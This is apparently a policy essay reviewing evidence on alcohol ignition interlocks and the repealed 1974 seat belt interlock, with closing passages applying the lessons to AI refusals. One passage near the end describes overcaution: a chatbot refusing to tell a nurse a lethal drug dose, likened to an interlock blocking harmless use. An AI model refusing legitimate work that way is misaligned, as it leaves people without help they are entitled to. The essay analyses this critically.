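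Ten of the 17 people in the interlock group who reoffended had installed an interlock. They may have driven other cars or fooled the device, which was easier with older models. Only two of the 158 people who had signed a waiver for the whole year reoffended. The restriction printed on their licenses may have deterred them, or people without cars may not drive much.

*Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers* (Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues, 2010) reports a second Maryland trial, with 1,927 drivers and a restriction lasting two years instead of one. The interlock group's risk was only 36 percent lower while the restriction was in force, which the researchers attribute mainly to weaker supervision. In the first trial, agency staff had watched the drivers closely and suspended those who broke the rules. By the second, the staff had changed and hardly anyone enforced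 the rules. Drivers who disconnected the device, refused retests or repeatedly tested above the legal limit faced no penalty, and the agency sent them a letter of congratulations when the two years ended.

Rauch and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and other things changed between the trials, including the legal alcohol limit. But a third Maryland trial gives it some support, suggesting that interlocks work better when someone reads their logs. *Preventing Driving Under the Influence (DUI)* (Hedin, Raphael and Shem Tov, 2026) reports that closer monitoring, backed by warning letters and gradually tougher penalties, cut failed breath tests and other breaches by 25 to 30 percent.

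Most other studies are not randomized. They compare drivers who installed an interlock with drivers whose licenses stayed suspended. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies for the Community Guide, a US series of reviews of public health measures. In the nine studies that estimated the effect of having an interlock installed, the median result was a 75 percent lower risk of rearrest.

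Drivers who install interlocks may be more careful than those who don't, which would make the devices look more effective than they are. In several of the studies, the drivers with interlocks were older or had higher incomes, although in some they had worse records. Elder and colleagues think this bias is small, for two reasons. The first Maryland trial, which avoided the bias by assigning drivers at random, found an effect of similar size. Drivers with interlocks also reoffended far more after the devices were removed, which is hard to explain if they were simply more careful people.

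Recent data from California suggest the bias can be large. Among people arrested there for drunk driving between 2019 and 2021, 2 to 3 percent of those who installed an interlock were rearrested within two years, compared with 10 to 12 percent of those who didn't. This looks like a reduction of more than 75 percent, close to the median in the review. But when Hedin and colleagues used a method designed to remove the difference between the two kinds of driver, the estimated reduction was only 17 percent.

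The study relies on a change in the law. From 2010, four California counties, including Los Angeles, ran a pilot that required an interlock after every drunk-driving conviction. At the start of 2019, a statewide rule replaced the pilot and covered only repeat offenders and people who had injured someone. Interlocks therefore became less common in the four pilot counties and more common in the other 54, for reasons unrelated to individual drivers' character.

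The first stage of the calculation measures how much the change in the law affected installations. In the 54 counties, the share of arrests followed by an installation within two years rose from 6.0 to 15.3 percent. In the four pilot counties it fell from 30.6 to 14.8 percent. The share in the 54 counties therefore rose by 25 percentage points relative to the share in the pilot counties.

The second stage compares changes in the rearrest rate, which rose by 1.10 percentage points in the 54 counties and 1.52 in the pilot counties, a difference of 0.42 points. This difference is an average over everyone arrested, but the new law changed whether an interlock was installed for only about a quarter of them. Dividing 0.42 by 0.25 gives a reduction of about 1.7 percentage points per installation. Without interlocks, about 10 percent would have been rearrested, so this is a reduction of about 17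 percent. The standard error implies a range of very roughly 5 to 28 percent.

This estimate assumes that rearrests would have followed parallel paths in the two groups of counties if the law had stayed the same. The pandemic, which began a year later, makes that assumption harder to trust. The estimate also covers the two years after an arrest, and many drivers had an interlock for only part of that time. A device that cut offenses by 64 percent while installed would cut them by only about 32 percent over two years if it was installed for one of those years. This explains some of the gap between 17 percent and the older figures, but probably not all of it.

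### After the device comes out

In the studies that Elder and colleagues reviewed, the benefit largely disappeared after the interlock was removed, with a median risk of rearrest only 7 percent below the comparison group's. In the second year of the first Maryland trial, 3.5 percent of the interlock group and 2.6 percent of the control group reoffended, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* suggests why drivers may drink and drive again after an interlock is removed. While it is installed, a driver can drink less, drive less, or do both as much as before but at separate times. The third option requires the smallest change, so it is probably the most common. For example, someone who always drinks with friends on Fridays can leave the car at home that night. After the interlock is removed, they no longer have that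 reason to leave the car at home.

Direct evidence on drinking itself is limited. In a small New York study that Hedin and colleagues describe, people drank less after their arrest and continued to drink less while they had an interlock. After it was removed, they drank more again, but still less than before the arrest. Their drinking first fell before the interlock was installed, so the arrest may have caused the drop.

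The second Maryland trial is the main exception. In the two years after the restriction ended, the interlock group's risk was still 26 percent lower than the control group's. Rauch and colleagues suggest that two years of failed starts might condition drivers in a way that one year does not, but they didn't test this explanation. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with a lasting reduction of anywhere from about 2 to 44 percent. Somewhat oddly, the trial with almost no enforcement produced the more durable effect. A longer restriction may well help, but one borderline result doesn't outweigh the rest of the evidence.

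If the underlying problem is drinking, it makes sense to try treating it. Sweden ran a program that was close to alcohol treatment with an interlock attached. None of its 171 participants were rearrested during the follow-up period, while drivers outside it reoffended at a rate of 4.4 percent per year. These figures make the program look better than it was, because they leave out participants whom the program expelled for not following their treatment plan. The interlock's log can at least help treatment providers, since failed breath tests predicted later offenses in a study of about 2,500 drivers in Alberta, Canada.

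Another approach is to remove the device only when the driver's record justifies it, instead of on a fixed date. Since 2011, Washington State has required four months without a violation before a driver can get a full license back. This gives drivers a reason to change their habits and keeps the interlock in the cars of those who don't. Elder and colleagues point out that a driver could pass by leaving the car parked, so they suggest also requiring a minimum number of breath tests or miles driven. So far, the case for compliance-based removal rests mostly on this reasoning rather than on data. Washington changed several other rules in the same decade, so the effect of this one is hard to isolate.

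### Who ends up with an interlock

Many people who are supposed to install an interlock never do. JLARC's *Ignition Interlock Device Compliance and Monitoring* (2026), an audit for Washington's legislature, followed 65,782 drivers who had to install one between January 2018 and June 2025. Only 41 percent had completed the requirement or had a device in their car at the end of the period. The state doesn't know why the rest had no device. Some may have stopped driving, as the law allows, and others may be driving illegally.

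The rate ranged from 30 percent among the lowest earners to 74 percent among the highest. An interlock costs about $2,700 a year in Washington, and fines and insurance can bring the total to $5,000. The median wage of the drivers who needed one was $28,000, half the statewide median. The state reimburses approved low-income drivers about $1,400, but they account for only 11 percent of installations, and JLARC estimates that more people are eligible. A $21 monthly fee paid by drivers with interlocks funds the reimbursements.

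The rate is even lower in California, where only 25 to 27 percent of the people whom the 2019 law required to install an interlock did so within two years of their arrest, according to *An Evaluation of an Expansion of the Use of Ignition Interlock Devices* (Hedin, Raphael and Shem-Tov, 2024). California uses a sliding scale under which the poorest drivers pay 10 percent of the program's costs, so subsidies alone evidently aren't enough to get most people to install the device.

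Six people in upstate New York who had ignored an interlock order told interviewers about cost, stigma, distrust of the authorities and a belief that nobody would enforce the order. Several were still driving, but more carefully and on routes where they expected fewer police. The sample is too small to prove much, but the answers fit Elder and colleagues' observation that people who have driven on a suspended license without getting caught have little reason to pay for an interlock.

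Drivers do seem more likely to install an interlock when the alternative is worse. About half of the drivers ordered to install one in New Mexico did so. In Santa Fe County, where for a time the courts put people who refused under house arrest, nearly three quarters did.

Figures like these are easy to misread because their denominators vary widely. Florida can claim that 93 percent of eligible offenders install an interlock, but Rauch and colleagues note that the rate may be as low as 43 percent if "eligible" includes people who never finished the other steps toward getting a license. The rate is even lower among everyone arrested, many of whom are never convicted.

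### Fewer arrests, but not always fewer crashes

Drunk-driving arrests matter mainly because drunk driving kills people, so interlocks should be judged by whether they reduce crashes. Several studies have found that drivers with interlocks crash more.

One of these is a 2004 report by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to Elder and colleagues, drivers in the state's interlock program were 84 percent more likely to crash than the comparison group, and for repeat offenders the figure was 130 percent. The report also looked at everyone whom judges had ordered to install an interlock after driving on a suspended license, including those who never installed one. By contrast, this group was 24 percent less likely to crash over three years, according to Hedin and colleagues, but no less likely to get another drunk-driving conviction.

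The California DMV's *Specific Deterrent Evaluation of the Ignition Interlock Pilot Program in California* (2016) found much the same among drivers in the four-county pilot. First offenders who got a license with an interlock were 73 percent less likely than suspended drivers to have a new drunk-driving conviction in the first six months, and 43 percent less likely in the next six. But their crash risk was 57 percent higher from about the fourth month and nearly double from about the seventh. Second offenders showed a similar pattern over a longer period. Across the groups, between a third and two fifths of the crashes injured or killed someone.

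The likely explanation is that people with interlocks, who could drive legally, drove more than the suspended drivers they were compared with. Many suspended drivers still drive, but they seem to make fewer trips. A study in Quebec that used single-vehicle crashes at night as a stand-in for drunk driving supports this. First offenders with interlocks had about as many of these crashes as suspended drivers did, but three and a half times as many crashes overall. Elder and colleagues add that in the 2004 California study, drivers with interlocks crashed about as often as ordinary Californians.

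A state that offers an interlock instead of a suspension therefore accepts a higher risk of crashes in exchange for a lower risk of drunk driving. The California DMV judged that expanding the pilot might prevent thousands of drunk-driving incidents but add hundreds of crashes, and it suggested combining interlocks with suspensions. That calculation doesn't include the benefit to people who can drive to work again, which is a major reason states offer interlocks.

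Hedin and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion. Using a two-stage method, they estimate that installing an interlock reduces crashes by 26 percent and crashes with injuries by 17 percent, although the injury result is statistically weak. The 26 percent figure covers all crashes, although their abstract describes it as a fall in alcohol-related crashes. When they looked separately at alcohol-related crashes, they found no effect.

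That combination is puzzling because a device that responds only to alcohol ought to reduce alcohol-related crashes first. Missing data may explain it, since at least 40 percent of the crash records contain nothing about drinking. Driving may also have changed differently in Los Angeles and the other pilot counties during the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to interlocks.

The 2016 and 2026 studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different comparison groups. The 2016 study compared drivers with interlocks to drivers who had lost their licenses. In the 2026 study, many of the people without interlocks could still drive legally, because a first offender in California can get a restricted license after 30 days of suspension. Drivers with interlocks might well be safer than drivers with ordinary restricted licenses and less safe than drivers with no license.

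### What happens when a whole state adopts interlocks

Studies of state laws avoid some of these problems because they count deaths or fatal crashes among all drivers. They can also detect general deterrence, meaning the law's effect on people who have never been caught driving drunk but want to avoid an interlock.

*State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) compared states with different interlock laws between 2001 and 2019, excluding California because its rules varied by county. Laws that required interlocks only for repeat offenders were associated with 9 percent fewer impaired drivers in fatal crashes than no interlock law. The figure was 20 percent when the law also covered first offenders with a very high alcohol level, and 26 percent when it covered everyone convicted.

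Two earlier studies summarized by Teoh and colleagues found smaller effects. Kaufman and Wiebe (2016) found that laws covering all offenders were associated with 15 percent fewer deaths in alcohol-related crashes. The review *Motor Vehicle Safety* reports this as 0.8 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, with a margin of error from 0.1 to 1.5. McGinty and colleagues (2017) found that fatal crashes with an impaired driver fell by 7 percent.

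Much of the difference comes from the studies' comparison groups. Kaufman and Wiebe compared states that covered all offenders with states that had weaker laws, many of which already required some interlocks. Teoh and colleagues' main figures use states with no requirement as the comparison. Comparing their all-offender states with their weaker-law states instead shrinks the reduction from 26 percent to between 8 and 19 percent, depending on the weaker law. Kaufman and Wiebe's 15 percent falls within that range.

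McGinty and colleagues measured crashes per licensed driver over a much longer period, from 1982 to 2013, and adjusted for the national rate of alcohol-related fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues object that this adjustment could hide part of the effect, because interlock laws that work would also lower the national rate. They instead compared impaired drivers with drivers in fatal crashes where nobody was impaired, in the same state and the same three months. Safer cars, worse weather or a fall in traffic should affect both groups.

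This comparison can't separate the effect of an interlock law from the effects of other drunk-driving measures a state adopts at the same time. If a legislature extends interlocks to first offenders and also pays for more police checkpoints, the comparison attributes the effects of both to the interlock law. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no consistent way to measure enforcement. The benefit also appears only after statistical adjustment. In 2019, states that required interlocks for all offenders had 32 impaired drivers for every 100 drivers in the comparison group, while states with no requirement had 29. States with a worse problem may be more likely to pass strict laws, so the raw figures don't show that the laws failed.

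California's pilot was a good test of general deterrence. The share of offenders who installed an interlock rose from 2.1 to 42.4 percent in the four pilot counties, and from 2.5 to 4.3 percent in the rest of the state. A 2015 evaluation, summarized by the California DMV, found no significant change in the rate of drunk-driving convictions among licensed drivers relative to the other counties. This held for both first convictions, which interlocks could reduce only by deterring people, and repeat convictions, which they should have reduced directly. A study in Nova Scotia did find that alcohol-related charges, convictions and crashes fell across the province after it introduced interlocks, so the question remains open. Still, most people who have never been arrested for drunk driving probably don't know what their county requires of offenders.

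### Multiplying strength by coverage

A block's effect on a whole group depends on its strength (how much it reduces the behavior among people who have it) and its coverage (how many people have it). The simplest estimate multiplies the two.

Suppose that, without interlocks, Washington's drivers with an interlock requirement would commit 100 new offenses in some period. If 41 percent of the drivers install the device, and it prevents 75 percent of their offenses, it prevents 41 × 0.75, or about 31 of the 100. This assumes that:

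- drivers who install an interlock would otherwise have offended as often as those who don't,
- the 75 percent is a real effect of the device and not a difference between the drivers,
- the device stays in the car for the whole period, and
- the requirement has no effect on people who ignore it.

The first two assumptions are probably wrong. If people who ignore the requirement are twice as likely to reoffend, installers account for only 26 of the 100 offenses, and interlocks prevent 19. Changing only the device's effectiveness, from 75 percent to the 17 percent in the recent California estimate, lowers the number prevented to 7. Hedin and colleagues make a similar calculation for everyone arrested in California, about 15 percent of whom install an interlock, and estimate that rearrests fall by just 2.5 percent.

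Even with the generous assumptions, raising the installation rate would prevent more offenses than improving the device. A perfect interlock would prevent 41 offenses at Washington's current installation rate, while the existing interlock would prevent about 56 if everyone installed it at the same rate as the highest earners.

The California pilot did not produce the reduction that this simple calculation predicts. About 47 percent of first offenders in the pilot counties installed an interlock, and those who got the restricted license had 43 to 73 percent fewer new convictions than suspended drivers. Multiplying these figures gives a predicted drop of 20 to 34 percent for first offenders as a group, but they had about as many convictions as similar offenders elsewhere in the state. Second offenders did slightly worse than their counterparts in other counties. The most natural explanation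 is that many of the people who installed an interlock would have avoided new convictions anyway.

The drivers with the most offenses, who most needed an interlock, were the least likely to install one. In the pilot counties, 47 percent of first offenders installed one, compared with 33 percent of second offenders and 16 percent of those with three or more offenses.

The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the largest estimate for state laws. Elder and colleagues cite estimates that 35 to 40 percent of the drinking drivers who die in crashes have a previous drunk-driving offense. If 41 percent of those people had an interlock, and it stopped 75 percent of their drunk driving, interlocks would prevent at most 12 percent of the deaths, even if nobody had the device removed. Blocking alone would prevent 26 percent only if nearly nine in ten previous offenders had a working interlock at any given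 time. Either the laws also deter many people who have never been convicted, an effect the California pilot did not find, or states with strict laws were improving for other reasons as well.

### What this means for AI refusals

AI developers usually test the strength of a refusal, such as by sending a model thousands of prohibited requests and counting how many it declines. They know much less about coverage, the share of people seeking dangerous help who would encounter the refusal. If models with a safeguard decline 95 percent of the dangerous requests they receive, but receive only 40 percent of all such requests, the safeguard stops 38 of every 100. Making the refusal perfect would stop two more, while extending it to 80 percent of requests would double the total. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good real ones. But a law that required a 99 percent refusal rate from a few large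 companies could easily strengthen refusals where wider coverage would stop more requests.

Average coverage can also obscure which people avoid a restriction. If persistent offenders are the most likely to avoid interlocks, people with a firm plan to hurt someone may be the most likely to seek out a model that won't refuse. Most of the people a refusal stops could be merely curious. Estimates of coverage should therefore treat the most dangerous users separately, although this is difficult.

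Comparing the users of strict models with the users of permissive ones can give a badly misleading estimate of how well refusals work. In the California data, the same comparison for interlocks suggested a reduction of more than 75 percent, when the better estimate was 17 percent. Changes in the law offer a fairer test. New York's and California's new rules for children's chatbots start six months apart in 2027, and many states have no such rules. Researchers could check whether self-harm among teenagers changes when and where the rules take effect, which would be better evidence than a count of refusals. The effect might be too small to detect, as it was for some outcomes in California, and legislators should be told if it is.

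Refusals also probably won't change what people want. A driver whose car won't start still wants to get home, and most drivers went back to their old risk once the interlock was removed. But a refusal needn't have an end date, so the developer can keep it in place for as long as the danger lasts. When other people can help with the motive, it makes sense to offer that help along with the refusal, as the state laws do by requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. Sweden's program paired interlocks with treatment for the same reason, though its results are too selective to show how much the treatment added.

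## Will the public accept a block on everyone? The seat belt interlock of 1974

Unlike the alcohol interlock, the seat belt interlock restricted nearly everyone who bought a 1974-model car in the United States. It roughly doubled seat belt use, which buzzers and advertising had barely changed. Congress still abolished the requirement 14 months after it took effect.

### A bargain over air bags

The interlock started as a concession to carmakers. NHTSA wanted passive restraints, mainly air bags, which protect people without any action on their part. In April 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company went to the White House to complain about the cost of safety rules, especially air bags. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) reconstructs what happened next from tapes, memos and sworn testimony. President Nixon had an aide tell the transportation secretary, John Volpe, to stop the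 air bag rule. Volpe protested, and after months of negotiation with carmakers, the government agreed to delay the passive restraint requirement until August 1975 if they installed seat belts with an interlock in the meantime.

Nobody seems to have chosen the interlock because the evidence favored it. Belt suppliers and two French carmakers suggested the idea to NHTSA in 1970, and Ford promoted it repeatedly in 1971. Albaum found no direct evidence that the White House proposed it. Douglas Toms, who ran NHTSA at the time, described the interlock as a way to grant the delay while doing something that seemed likely to raise belt use. Albaum had been an officer of an insurance company that supported air bag requirements and does not claim to be neutral, but this part of the account rests largely on documents.

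General Motors and Chrysler liked the delay but expected the interlock to be unreliable. By the spring of 1973, American Motors and Fiat had joined them in asking NHTSA to drop it, and a federal advisory committee on vehicle safety also opposed it. NHTSA replied that the carmakers' worries were speculative and that quality control was their responsibility. Carmakers could choose air bags instead, but General Motors planned only 50,000 cars with air bags for the 1974 model year, so almost every buyer got an interlock.

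### What the trials had shown

NHTSA staff finished a small trial of the interlock in February 1971, before the agency proposed the device that October, though Albaum writes that no research on it existed at the time of the proposal. Perel and Ziegler (1971), in *An Evaluation of a Safety Belt Interlock System*, tested the interlock in 18 government cars that federal employees borrowed for business trips. Of the 120 people whose answers they analyzed, 95 percent wore their belts, and 69 percent said they would not object if all new cars had to have an interlock.

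Perel and Ziegler warned that these people were not typical. Two thirds of them said they already wore belts more than half the time in their own cars, when average belt use nationally was 30 to 40 percent. The researchers also set aside 33 of the 174 questionnaires because the device had malfunctioned, so the results show what people thought of a working interlock. Some drivers still resented having to buckle up to move the car a few feet, and some suggested a switch to turn the interlock off for short distances, which the 1974 cars did not have.

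The Transportation Research Board found only one NHTSA-funded study that compared belt use with and without the interlock before the rule took effect. In that study, *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems*, Cohen and Brown (1973) equipped rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina, with four belt systems in turn. A counter in the trunk recorded each engine start and each time the driver pulled out the belt. The study began more than six months after NHTSA formally adopted the rule, so it could not have informed the decision.

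Drivers used the belt on 23 percent of trips in cars with no warning system, 51 percent with the standard buzzer and light, 49 percent with a reminder that also checked the order of events, and 56 percent with the interlock. Belt use with a working interlock should have been close to 100 percent, so either drivers were already getting around the device or the counters missed some belt use. Only 94 people drove the interlock cars, and the difference between the interlock and the reminders could easily be due to chance. The study therefore gave little reason to think that blocking the engine would do more than a buzzer.

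Nearly a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. Another 19 percent of the interlock drivers said they would modify it. Rental cars were a poor test of this, because people are less likely to tamper with a car they don't own. In 1972 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, observed privately owned cars and found belt use of 18 percent in those with the buzzer and 16 percent in those without it.

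### Belt use on the road

The interlock worked much better than the buzzer, at least at first. The Transportation Research Board describes a 1975 study by Leon Robertson that compared belt use at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas. In 1974 models, 59 percent of drivers wore a belt, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models, which had only the buzzer and light. Among 1972 models, the buzzer made almost no difference.

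A larger survey, *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), covered nearly 30,000 people in 1974 models in 19 cities. Drivers' belt use averaged 67 percent, which the Transportation Research Board presents as the interlock's initial effect. But that average covers nine months in which use among drivers and front passengers together fell from 76 percent in February 1974 to 51 percent in October. In 1973 models, it stayed between 24 and 28 percent.

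Most of the early change was in how people wore the belt. Between February and July, the share wearing both the lap and shoulder belts fell from 64 to 44 percent, while the share wearing only the lap belt rose from 12 to 29 percent. After July, many more people wore no belt at all. The House of Representatives' vote against the interlock in August may have encouraged this, but observers may also have judged the shoulder belt differently from month to month. Less carefully checked counts suggest that belt use then stayed at about half until February 1975.

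Westefeld and Phillips also interviewed 2,226 drivers of 1974 models by telephone. A third said that someone had disabled the interlock in their car, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. That was close to the share of rental drivers who had said they would disable it. Another 13 percent left the interlock working but got around it, for example by buckling the belt behind their back or hooking it to the door handle. The interlock was disabled in 30 percent of cars that their drivers had owned for up to six months and in 40 percent of those owned for 15 to 18 months.

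Among people who drove over 20,000 miles a year, 43 percent had a disabled interlock, compared with 28 percent of those who drove under 10,000. The drivers most exposed to crashes therefore had the least protection, much as the worst repeat offenders were the least likely to install alcohol interlocks.

The interlock's effect on injuries is less clear than its effect on belt use. Albaum cites a Highway Safety Research Institute analysis of crashes serious enough for a car to need towing. The researchers found that the combined lap and shoulder belt in 1974 models reduced severe injuries more than the lap belt in 1973 models, and that ten times as many people wore the full system. Yet they found little reduction in severe injuries between the two model years overall. James Gregory, who ran NHTSA during the repeal, later said the interlock had saved lives. That is likely, given how well belts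 work, but nobody seems to have produced a good count.

### What people disliked

In the telephone survey, 59 percent of drivers had an unfavorable impression of the interlock and 36 percent a favorable one. Even among people who usually wore both parts of the belt, 41 percent disliked it.

Their reasons were mostly practical. Of all the drivers interviewed, 12 percent had disabled or evaded the interlock because it was inconvenient, 12 percent because the belt was uncomfortable, and 11 percent because they made short trips or got in and out often. Six percent wanted to start the engine for a special purpose, such as warming it up or working on it. Only 5 percent said they opposed the interlock on principle, although some of the 10 percent who cited a generally negative attitude may have felt the same way.

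Malfunctions made things worse. Nineteen percent of drivers reported one, and for 9 percent the car wouldn't start even after they had fastened the belt. About half of those who had a malfunction were still driving with it uncorrected.

By October 19, 1973, two months after the rule took effect, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock and estimated that over 98 percent were opposed. Jerry Mashaw, a historian of the agency, told Roos (2020), in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire*, that Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre," the firing of the Watergate prosecutor. Mashaw was recalling this rather than citing a count, but Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* also noted the mail at the time, attributing the House vote to the volume and vehemence of constituents' letters.

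### The repeal

On August 12, 1974, the House voted 339 to 49 for an amendment by Representative Louis Wyman of New Hampshire that would have banned the interlock requirement and every belt warning except a light. Members told stories about stranded motorists and argued for freedom of choice. The amendment's strongest opponent, John Moss of California, concentrated on protecting the air bag rule. He made little effort to save the interlock, which he said was the product of White House interference.

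The Senate voted 64 to 21 against the interlock on September 11, 1974. Senators then withdrew the measure because it was attached to a highway bill instead of the companion to the House bill, but the vote had shown negotiators where the Senate stood. President Gerald Ford approved the final law on October 27, though some histories give October 28, the date of his signing statement. In *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, Ford (1974) called the interlock "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual" but also urged everyone to wear seat belts.

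The law barred federal safety standards from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way to comply, according to the White House file on the bill, *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974). It did the same for any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Carmakers could still install either device voluntarily, as NHTSA confirmed in a 2004 letter to an inventor who wanted a new mandate.

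The same law also dealt with interlocks already on the road. It barred carmakers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling required safety equipment but exempted belt interlocks and buzzers, so a garage could legally disconnect a customer's interlock. The exemption survives in the U.S. Code (*49 USC 30122*). The ban never applied to private individuals, so owners could also disconnect their own interlocks.

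In 2012, Congress loosened the restriction on NHTSA. The earlier law barred any safety standard that would "require or allow" a carmaker to comply by using a belt interlock. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 30124*, bars only standards that require one, and it doesn't limit buzzers. NHTSA could therefore accept an interlock as one way to meet a standard. The ban covers only seat belts, so it doesn't stop NHTSA from requiring a device that detects a drunk driver.

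### What the backlash cost

The light and chime that replaced the interlock in February 1975 barely raised belt use. The Transportation Research Board could find no scientific basis for their length of four to eight seconds. When NHTSA tested the reminder on rental cars at the Phoenix airport, belt use was 13.1 percent with it and 12.8 percent with no reminder. The same study concluded that the best system would add a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up. The law would have allowed this, since it limited buzzers and not lights, but NHTSA kept the weaker requirement.

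Belt use in the 1974 models kept falling. A later government survey, reported by Automotive Fleet, found that 29 percent of drivers in those cars wore belts, compared with 24 percent in 1975 models and 21 percent in 1976 models. Robertson's *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock* found somewhat higher use, about a third of drivers in 1976 models and similar shares in 1974 and 1975 models. Both surveys suggest that most of the interlock's benefit disappeared within a few years and that it persuaded few people to keep wearing belts.

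The repeal also made other safety measures harder to adopt. The 1974 law required NHTSA to hold a hearing before issuing any air bag rule and then submit the rule to Congress, which could reject it within 60 days. NHTSA had proposed such a rule in March and cited the interlock debate as a reason to put off a final decision. Later that year, Congress abolished grants meant to reward states for passing seat belt laws. Albaum says the reaction to the interlock hampered air bag regulation for ten years.

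The interlock isn't solely to blame for this, because carmakers were fighting air bags before it existed. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) includes public anger about belts among the reasons that NHTSA largely stopped writing ambitious rules by the mid-1980s, but gives more weight to the agency's defeats in court. Still, in 2004, 30 years after an interlock experiment that lasted little more than a year, the Transportation Research Board found that both NHTSA and the carmakers were wary of any technology that the public might consider intrusive.

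### How belt use eventually rose

Laws that punished people for not wearing belts succeeded where the interlock failed. The Australian state of Victoria passed the first in 1970, and belt use in its cities reached 75 percent. In the first nine months, vehicle occupant deaths were 24 percent lower than in the same period a year earlier. Twelve US state legislatures considered similar bills in 1972, but none passed one.

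The carmakers changed this. In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered them to phase in air bags or automatic belts, but offered to drop the requirement if states with two thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. The industry lobbied hard for such laws, which would cost it much less than air bags. New York passed the first one, and Roos reports that belt use there reached 70 percent in less than a year. Too few of the new laws met Dole's conditions, so the industry had to install air bags anyway, but by 1992 state belt laws covered 93 percent of Americans.

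Enforcement mattered a great deal. Some states let police stop a driver just for being unbelted, while others let them write a ticket only after stopping the driver for something else. In 2002, belt use was 80 percent in the first group and 69 percent in the second, which included New Hampshire, where the law doesn't require adults to wear belts. States with fines and court costs of at least $30 had use rates about 6 points higher than states with lower penalties. These are simple comparisons, and states with strict enforcement may differ in other ways. But the Transportation Research Board attributes most of the gains of the 1990s to stronger laws and to well-publicized police campaigns such as "Click It or Ticket." National belt use reached 75 percent in 2002 and, according to *Motor Vehicle Safety*, 85 percent in 2010.

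Belt laws were unpopular at first too. A Michigan legislator who proposed one got hate mail comparing him to Hitler, and at least eight states rejected them on ideological grounds. In a 1978 survey, people preferred automatic protection by two to one over policies that forced them to wear belts, whether through an interlock or fines. States imposed fines anyway, and most people got used to them. Polls taken before a rule exists may therefore be a poor guide to how people will feel after living with it. If Perel and Ziegler's respondents represented the public at all, they made the opposite error and overestimated how well people would accept the interlock.

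### Why the interlock failed

Like the interlock, the state belt laws forced people to wear belts, mainly for their own good, at a time when few people did. The laws therefore help test the usual explanations, but only roughly, because attitudes may have changed in the decade between the two.

Unreliable devices explain part of the failure. In a 2004 letter, NHTSA blamed sensors that couldn't reliably detect whether someone was in the seat and wearing the belt. But only 19 percent of drivers reported a malfunction, while 59 percent disliked the interlock. Even if every driver who reported a malfunction disliked the interlock, at least two thirds of the critics reported none. Malfunctions probably mattered more in Congress, where a simple story about a stranded motorist was hard to answer.

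NHTSA also blamed low belt use in its letter, since it meant the interlock annoyed most of the population. The telephone survey seems to support this, since 87 percent of drivers who usually wore no belt disliked the interlock, but a dislike of belts could explain both why they didn't wear one and why they disliked the interlock. In Perel and Ziegler's trial, people who rarely wore lap belts were a little more willing to accept the interlock than people who usually did. Low use made a mandate harder to introduce, but it didn't make failure inevitable. Only 14 percent of Americans regularly wore belts in the early 1980s, shortly before New York's law succeeded.

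Haste is a better explanation, though mainly because it left design flaws unfixed. The 1971 trial had already found malfunctions, uncomfortable shoulder straps and annoyance at buckling up to move a few feet, and all three problems reappeared in 1974. A longer trial in private cars might have persuaded NHTSA to let drivers idle the engine or move slowly without a belt. The block would then have applied only when the car was moving fast enough for the belt to matter much.

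The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has since tested a less strict version, which lets the engine start but keeps the car out of gear until the occupants buckle up. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that the 32 volunteers in Maryland had all recently received a citation for not wearing a belt. The institute concluded that such a device could raise belt use if carmakers reintroduced it. This design addresses the complaint about warming up the engine but not the one about moving the car up a driveway. A trial this small can't show how millions of buyers would react.

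A deeper objection is that the interlock mainly protected people from themselves, while drunk driving laws also protect everyone else on the road. President Ford relied on this idea when he called the interlock an intrusion into individual life. In the same statement, he asked Americans not to exceed the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour and did not call that an intrusion, although the speed limit also saved fuel.

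Seat belts also benefit people other than the wearer. *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom* points out that they save resources that would otherwise go toward treating the injured, so other people share the cost when someone doesn't wear one. More importantly, belt laws protect the same people from the same danger as the interlock did, and nearly every state has kept them. A mandate can therefore survive even if it protects people from themselves, though they will probably tolerate less inconvenience from it. Someone who has to buckle up just to move the car out of the garage can reasonably doubt that the rule is protecting anyone.

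Industry opposition also mattered, but less than one might expect. Most carmakers disliked the interlock, and by September 1974 even Iacocca, whose company had promoted it, wanted it gone. But they disliked air bags more, and Congress left NHTSA some power to require those. The interlock also had no defender. NHTSA considered it a stopgap, and the industry had accepted it to delay an air bag requirement. When safety groups and insurers mobilized after the House vote, they fought for air bags. In the 1980s, carmakers funded the push for belt laws.

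The clearest difference between the interlock and belt laws is that a belt law leaves the car working. An unbelted driver can move the car up the driveway, warm up the engine or reach a hospital, and the police will almost never interfere. The interlock applied every time a driver started the car, whether or not there was any danger. Drivers could also disable it permanently by pulling a plug, while a belt law is much harder to evade for good. The interlock was therefore more intrusive on an ordinary day and easier to get rid of, and this combination probably explains its failure better than any single cause.

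### Which of these problems AI refusals share

AI refusals can easily block people when there is little or no danger. A chatbot that refuses to tell a nurse what dose of a drug would be lethal is like an interlock that won't let someone back out of a garage. If the law required that refusal, legislators would hear from the nurse but never from someone saved by another refusal, because nobody knows who was saved. A mistaken refusal is at least quicker to correct than a faulty seat sensor.

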